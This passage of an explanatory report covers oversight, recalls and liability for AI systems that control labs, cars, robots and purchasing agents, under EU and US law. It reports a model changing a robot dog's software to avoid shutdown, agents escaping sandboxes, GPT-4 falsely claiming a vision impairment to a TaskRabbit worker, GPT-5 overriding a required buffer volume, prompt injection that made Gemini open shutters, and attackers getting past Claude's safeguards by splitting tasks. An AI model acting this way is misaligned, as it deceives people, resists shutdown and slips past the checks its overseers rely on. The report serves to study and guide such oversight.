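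GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, each testing up to 78 recipes four times. The team asked it for twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed validation. Over six rounds in six months, the robots ran 480 plates with 29,527 different recipes. The best of these recipes made protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

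It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5. The team compared its costs with figures from the earlier paper and did not retest the old recipe. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when staff gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and that same paper, but also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. In *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, Buntz (2026) also cautions against giving the AI sole credit. The result may not carry over to other proteins. When the team tried one of the new recipes on 12 others, a standard test detected only six.

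Two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws that the validation software didn't catch. On one, GPT-5 tried to override the required amount of a buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. On the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well, so no protein formed. The team added a rule against the first mistake. The rate of flaws is low, but it includes only those that somebody noticed afterwards.

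Smith and colleagues also tried an AI reviewer. In the first three rounds, a language model in the role of a senior scientist scored the designs, but some of the best recipes came from designs with low scores. The fixed rules were more useful because they limited the experiments to what the robots could do. Staff had written the robots' procedures, so GPT-5 could change a recipe but not, for example, the way an instrument moved.

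### What a remote laboratory could check

A laboratory that accepts orders over the internet could impose similar limits on a customer's AI agent. The simplest limit is a list of permitted materials. If every ingredient comes from the laboratory's own shelves, its software can check each volume and temperature and reject known dangerous combinations. New materials would need a person's approval, as GPT-5's suggestions did at Ginkgo.

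Samples that customers send in are harder to check, because the label on a tube doesn't prove what is in it. The laboratory can test some samples, refuse materials it can't identify, and screen customers and DNA sequences as careful DNA suppliers do. If a customer writes new procedures for the robots, the laboratory has to review those as well as the ingredients, since a safe mixture can become dangerous if it gets too hot.

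Even after all these checks, a laboratory may not know the customer's purpose. Someone could divide a harmful project among three laboratories so that each sees an ordinary experiment. A laboratory has one advantage over a software company. It holds the physical product, so it can have a specialist review an unusual result before shipping anything, although that won't help if the customer wanted the data rather than the product.

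### Where and when a driverless car may operate

Driverless cars have some of the most developed oversight of any machines that AI systems operate around the public. A car may drive itself only under permitted conditions, which include the area, type of road, speed and weather. These limits work like the pump's pressure band, except that the car also has to detect when conditions have changed.

On 20 April 2026, an empty self-driving taxi run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water it might be unable to cross, slowed down, and drove on. That day, Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions to keep all 3,791 affected cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding. The change counted as a temporary remedy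 for a recall, although no car had to go to a garage. A company can use such changes to restrict a whole fleet within hours, but only if it can predict where the danger will be.

To enter the market, US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. Stan (2026) contrasts two companies' approaches in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. Zoox asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) for permission for its robotaxi and received it in July. Tesla certified up to 1,000 of its Cybercabs itself, and NHTSA is now investigating.

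### Remote help and crash reports

When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a scene, it can send a request for help to a person in a remote centre. That person can answer a question or suggest a path, but according to Waymo, the software continues to drive the car. Steering and braking therefore don't rely on a mobile connection, and the car needs something safe to do while it waits.

Remote help for driverless cars is least reliable when the same problem affects the whole fleet. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. So many Waymo cars asked remote staff for confirmation at dark junctions that requests piled up, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Suppose a fleet has 300 cars and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. If each car asks for help once every ten minutes, the remote help centre needs at least 15 people. If a power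 cut makes each car ask once every two minutes, it needs at least 75.

NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the agency the same day and sent the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026), which opened an investigation. The system depends on companies reporting crashes fully. Cruise's first reports on the San Francisco crash left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and the company paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2024.

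### Waymo's construction-zone recalls

Crash reports miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed sections of freeway. The Washington Times (2026) gives the dates of the spring incidents, and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes the autumn incidents.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
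| 11 April | A car near Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone |
| 19 April | The same thing happened five more times |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane |
| 8 June | Waymo decided to issue a recall |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars entered closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo restricted where its cars could drive |
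| 9 November | Three more cars entered a construction zone marked with cones |
| 10–11 November | Waymo added further restrictions |
| Mid-November | California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo filed papers for two new recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, a rule meant to protect passengers could lead the car towards road workers.

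The 11 autumn incidents caused no crashes or injuries, but they followed a recall for the same kind of behaviour, and the last three happened only three days after Waymo introduced new restrictions. California's ban kept Waymo's driverless cars off the freeway, so they couldn't enter closed lanes there even if their recognition of cones hadn't improved. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other US markets too. The state could act quickly because it controls permission to operate, whereas a federal recall leaves the company to develop the remedy.

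Waymo's fix for how its cars behave around school buses is also in doubt. In December 2025, the company recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had installed the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, The Straits Times).

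The second of the November recalls followed a similar mistake. In May, a car stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove into the junction without permission and hit another vehicle. A simple rule could require a car to stay stopped until it sees a signal to go or a remote worker confirms that the way is clear. That would prevent this kind of mistake, but a car might block the junction long after the officer had left.

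### Robots and devices in the home

Home devices usually operate without a trained supervisor. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested whether language models would approve harmful tasks for robots. Every model failed, and several accepted a request to take away a person's wheelchair or other mobility aid. The researchers assessed only the models' answers and didn't use physical robots, so the results don't measure how often a robot would succeed at these tasks.

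*Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), by Ben Nassi and colleagues, showed on real devices that text planted in material Google's Gemini assistant read could make it open a flat's shutters and switch on the boiler. Google had advance notice and added protections. A boiler normally has a thermostat that cuts it off if it overheats, whatever the assistant does. Shutters and door locks have no equivalent safeguard, because opening them at the wrong time can itself be the harm. A lock could require a code that the resident types on the door itself.

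Language models can also fail at ordinary tasks when they control robots. Andon Labs' *Butter-Bench* (2025) tested them on household tasks using a small wheeled robot. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, compared with 95% for people. Newer models may do better.

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems, reported in early 2026 that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes changed the robot's software to avoid being shut down. A stop button should therefore cut power to the motors directly, without relying on any software the model can edit. A robot that lifts patients would also need brakes that lock when it loses power, or pressing the button could make it drop someone.

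### What the EU will require from January 2027

The EU's Machinery Regulation will make some of these precautions compulsory from 20 January 2027. Older guides may give the date as 14 January, which was later officially corrected (IBF Solutions). The old directive from 2006 still covers machines that reach the EU market before the new date (Baker McKenzie, 2025), so the hospital wouldn't have to replace its existing pump.

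The manufacturer must assess a machine's risks, demonstrate that it meets the safety requirements, and supply instructions that users can easily understand. The regulation adds rules for machines whose behaviour can change through learning. Their control systems must keep them within their defined task and movement space, record data on safety-related decisions, and allow people to correct the machine at any time. Neither the machine nor its users may change the rules of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A manufacturer of AI-controlled pumps could meet that requirement by giving the AI no access to the safety switch.

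Manufacturers must also design control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attacks. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour. If a model stops learning before sale, its manufacturer might argue that it falls outside this category, which could exclude many products. The regulation also leaves road cars and many household appliances to other laws.

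The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the regulation without moving the January date. It leaves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery to later acts of the European Commission. According to Eurogip, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, the amendment's effect will depend on what those acts contain. Until the Commission adopts them, manufacturers can use technical standards adopted under the EU's AI Act to show that they comply.

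## Duties of model providers, operators, interface owners and the state

If an AI-controlled pump bursts a pipe, the hospital, the pump's manufacturer and the company that supplies the AI model can each argue that one of the others should have prevented it. A fair division of duties depends on what each party can see, refuse and repair. For the hospital's purchasing agent, the comparison looks like this:

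| Party | Can see | Can refuse | Can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text going into and out of its model, for all its customers | A customer, or a kind of request | The model, for every customer at once |
| Operator (the hospital) | Its agent's full record, its stock and its budget | Any call that passes through its own software | Its limits, tools and data; it can also return goods |
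| Interface owner (the supplier) | Every order it receives, whoever sends it | Any order | Its own records and security flaws; it can also cancel or refund |

Suppose a hospital's AI agent needs 4,000 gloves but orders 4,000 boxes. The model provider is best placed to discover that its model makes the same mistake at other hospitals, and it can correct the model for all of them. The hospital knows it uses ten boxes a day. The supplier can hold an order that is 100 times the usual size, even if it doesn't know an AI system placed it.

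When several parties could have prevented the same mistake, the law can place the loss on the one that could have done so most cheaply, as Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose a check for unusually large orders would cost €3,000 for the supplier to build, or €500 at each of its 300 hospital customers. The hospitals would together spend €150,000, fifty times as much as the supplier. But the supplier earns money from large orders, so it may not build the check until a contract or a law requires it.

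### What a provider can do through its API

A provider that runs a model only on its own servers can decide who uses it, and can ask for proof of identity before opening an account. Such checks were first proposed for cloud companies, which rent out the computers that train models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that training customers are large and easy to identify, while API requests are small, numerous and often generated by programs. The provider may know that an account belongs to a hospital without knowing which employee or agent is using it.

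A model provider can also reserve some of a model's abilities for approved customers. In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions. This lets the provider help a security team test its own network without giving every subscriber the same help. The restriction works only as well as the vetting, since a genuine security company could still use the model on someone else's network.

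Finally, the provider can look for misuse and suspend accounts. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and traced it to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), says the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic investigated for ten days, closed accounts as it found them and warned the victims. It could see the whole campaign, while each victim could see at most the attack on itself. But the group had already broken into some organisations by splitting the work into small tasks that looked harmless and claiming to be doing defensive testing.

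### What a provider can't see or control

Anthropic says it has no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions of agent activity. A request often contains the conversation so far, but if the hospital's purchasing agent passes a job to an ordering agent, the provider may receive two conversations that look unrelated. Anthropic can follow a whole task in Claude Code because it built that product, but it can't do the same for agents that customers build.

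These powers disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then run a copy and fine-tune it (train it further) so that it stops refusing requests. Published weights also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when it needed a model to read its attack logs.

Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use. Fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already uses commercially, though this rating doesn't measure how well the methods withstand an attack. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against a technically strong state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but controls on outside platforms, such as a supplier's limit on order sizes, can still work afterwards.

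### Cursor and the cost of dependence

A model provider that can suspend a dangerous customer can also cut off one that has done nothing wrong. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, the programming tool SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives 12 November as the proposed shutoff date and says Cursor would get no future models before then. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Twitter and xAI, both now part of SpaceX, had broken their terms with OpenAI before. It also cited its responsibility for how customers use Astra.

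OpenAI sells a competing tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as turning model access into a competitive instrument. Both motives could be real, and Cursor's customers could not tell how much each mattered. IDC notes that developers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys, so the cutoff would have been disruptive but not total.

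OpenAI did not cut off Cursor's access to its models as planned. On 12 November, it extended the access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, two days after SpaceX replaced the Cursor name with Grok Build, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the deal includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs. The companies haven't explained what those protections are, and Clubic notes that OpenAI gave no reason for changing its mind.

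Cursor had 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided. With that notice, a hospital that needed four months to test a replacement model would have had to go back to ordering by hand. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that the EU's cloud switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, so they would not protect a hospital whose provider cut it off. The hospital should negotiate a longer notice period and keep a second model tested. It should also keep its limits, approval steps and logs in its own software, so that it can change models without rebuilding them.

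### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must automatically log events while they run, and the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation using it must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority.

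Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The dates in this table come from the Act as amended, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
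|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | People must learn that they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | Log and oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess benefit claims or job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

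The duties apply to other older systems only if someone significantly changes their design. A company that puts a system on the market in November 2027 could therefore avoid the log requirement for years, as long as no one makes such a change.

These duties would probably never apply to the hospital's purchasing agent. The Act lists high-risk uses mainly by purpose, and buying gloves isn't on the list. An agent that spends €60,000 a day may therefore need no log, while a program that only recommends whether someone should receive a benefit must have one. This makes sense for protecting people's rights, which is the Act's main concern, but the high-risk label is a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do. The duty in the table's first row does apply to the agent, because it emails suppliers' staff.

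The Act regulates models separately. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari observes that this threshold does not count the computing a model uses after training, although a model can become more capable by working longer on each task or by running inside an agent.

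A voluntary Code of Practice describes how providers can comply. On 28 October, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one of the Code's commitments. The commitment requires a provider to assign the tasks of overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangements work. The provider must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The EU's AI Office supervises these providers, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the Office's enforcement role.

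An Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 makes it a crime to leave out mandatory safeguards or human oversight in a high-risk AI system if doing so endangers life or safety. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* adds that people harmed by an AI system can obtain evidence, benefit from a rebuttable presumption that the system caused the harm, and sue the liability insurer directly. It is unclear how far the criminal offence can reach before December 2027, since most of the EU's oversight duties don't yet apply.

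### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software and AI systems as products, including those that run in the cloud. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive does not cover claims by businesses or damage to property used only for work, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that a company selling an agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

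| What a defective AI system does | Who can claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| Bursts a pipe, and the ceiling falls on a patient | The patient, but not the hospital for its ceiling |
| Deletes a family's photographs | The family |
| Buys a $900 flight against a $400 limit | Nobody |
| Orders 4,000 boxes of gloves for a hospital | Nobody |

The directive therefore does little for victims of the mistakes that purchasing and payment agents are most likely to make. These victims still depend on contracts, payment rules and national negligence law.

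Liability for physical harm extends far along the supply chain. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) lists importers and own-brand sellers among those who may have to pay, along with anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control. A company that sells a hospital robot built on another company's model can't avoid liability by blaming the model. It also remains liable if the defect came from an update it controlled or from a missing safety update, and it owes no less if a hacker contributed to the harm.

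Good logs may determine who wins a product liability case. If a defendant ignores a court's order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. Germany's new law, published on 27 October, also lets courts order disclosure from third parties such as software providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A patient suing the robot's manufacturer might obtain the model provider's records this way. But the provider could withhold trade secrets, and its refusal wouldn't create a presumption against the manufacturer.

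Not every country will be ready for the new EU Product Liability Directive. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Spain as still at an early stage in late October. The old rules will apply alongside the new ones for about ten years because they still cover products already on the market.

A proposed companion law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this has left and the case for a new European approach. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October that software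 and AI should count as products too. British law hasn't changed yet, as the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report should follow late that year.

### Rules in the United States and Canada

The United States has no general federal law on what AI agents may do, but older rules bind the people who use them. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms. An American hospital couldn't cancel the glove order just because nobody had read it. It would need another ground, such as a mistake so obvious that the supplier must have noticed it.

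Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the harm or that they couldn't have foreseen it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger for the chatbot's wrong advice about refunds.

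California also requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Both laws are about catastrophic risks from models, so neither would require anyone to report the gloves.

### Identifiers, logs and public monitoring

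Regulators directly see very few of the actions agents take, so they depend on what companies record and share. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, 2024) proposes that companies that run agents for users attach identifiers to them, monitor their behaviour in real time and keep logs of their activity. Regulators could use totals from the identifiers to measure how much agents do in each part of the economy.

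Chan chose these companies because they tend to have access to everything an agent reads and writes. Anthropic's trouble with API sessions shows that this assumption can fail. For agents that people run themselves, Chan suggests that cloud companies could investigate unusually heavy use of computing power and a bank could demand a signature identifying the agent. To limit the tracking and exclusion that identifiers can lead to, he suggests collecting the information only in fields such as finance and law, or recording that an agent used a tool but not what it did with the tool.

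A regulator can learn something about how agents are used without seeing any private data. In a trial monitoring project with the UK government's financial authorities, Stein used his count of published MCP tools to track those that let agents make financial transactions. A sudden rise in downloads of payment tools could warn a regulator before banks notice more payments from agents. Download data also show roughly where tools are used. About half of all use came from the United States, a fifth from Western Europe and a twentieth from China, although the registry behind these figures mostly serves Western developers. The method can't show which bank uses a tool, so Stein suggests combining it with information some regulators already collect on which AI models critical firms depend on.

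Regulators would learn more about which controls work if they also received reports of near-misses. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covers only events that led to harm, so it leaves out a mistaken payment that a limit stopped. Unlike the AI Act, the FCA's planned reports from financial firms would cover near-misses.

NASA has collected near-miss reports through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty from the aviation regulator. Reports to a similar system for AI could include the model's version, the attempted action and the control that stopped it. If 50 hospitals using the same version of a model each blocked two orders a year in which it confused single gloves with boxes of gloves, no hospital would have much reason to suspect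 the model, but their 100 combined reports would give the provider something to repair. Regulators would need to interpret the totals carefully, because a hospital that reports many near-misses may simply have better checks than others.

### Should rules govern actions or models?

Much of the law described so far applies to an action regardless of which system performs it, while the EU's systemic-risk duties apply to a model regardless of its use. Researchers disagree about which approach to prioritize.

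In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for defences close to where harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether it is for marketing or phishing, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender and the link. Narayanan and Kapoor expect established methods, such as limited permissions and circuit breakers, to keep working for much more capable systems. Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal to require outside evidence follows the same approach, since it governs the action rather than the agent's reasoning.

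The best evidence for this view comes from systems without modern AI. A limit on outgoing trading orders would have stopped Knight Capital's old program, and it would also stop an agent or an open model whose refusals someone had trained away. Screening orders for synthetic DNA likewise applies regardless of what kind of system places the order.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues call for control over models as well. They warn that highly capable autonomous systems could win people's trust, acquire resources and exploit software weaknesses, and they want governments to be able to license the development of such systems and halt it if necessary. Controls on channels protect only the routes that someone has thought of. OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face through an internal service that wasn't supposed to give them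 internet access, and another of its agents entered Australia's Medicare portal through a flaw that required no login. An inventory of tools and credentials would probably not have listed either route.

An AI system can also act through a person. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to get help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle. Researchers operated TaskRabbit for the model, so the test doesn't show that GPT-4 could have managed alone.

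Some arithmetic supports Bengio and colleagues. Suppose an agent can try 100 systems that nobody has listed, and each has an independent 99% chance of keeping it out. The chance that all of them hold is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the agent gets in somewhere about 63% of the time. A provider that trains the agent not to try, or withdraws it when it does, protects all 100 systems at once.

There are still good arguments for governing actions rather than models. An operator doesn't have to list every forbidden route if its software allows only the permitted ones. A person who orders DNA or sends a payment on an agent's behalf meets the same checks as the agent would. Safety training is also fallible, since training that holds in 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once in 100. Concentrating control in a few providers has drawbacks too, as Cursor's customers learned.

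These replies are convincing for payments and orders, which must pass through a bank or a supplier that can recognise them. They are weaker for hacking, where the agent succeeds by finding a route the system's owner didn't know about. OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to allow only permitted routes, and the agents got out anyway. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that an agent could also split a harmful goal into steps that each pass their checks. Some harm never reaches a checkpoint, for example when a person follows a model's instructions at home with materials that no supplier screens.

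The usefulness of model controls also depends on how long dangerous abilities remain limited to companies that apply them. If openly released models match Astra's hacking ability a year later, OpenAI's restrictions will have delayed wider access to that ability by a year. The delay will help only if banks, hospitals and government agencies use it to repair the systems that such models could break into.
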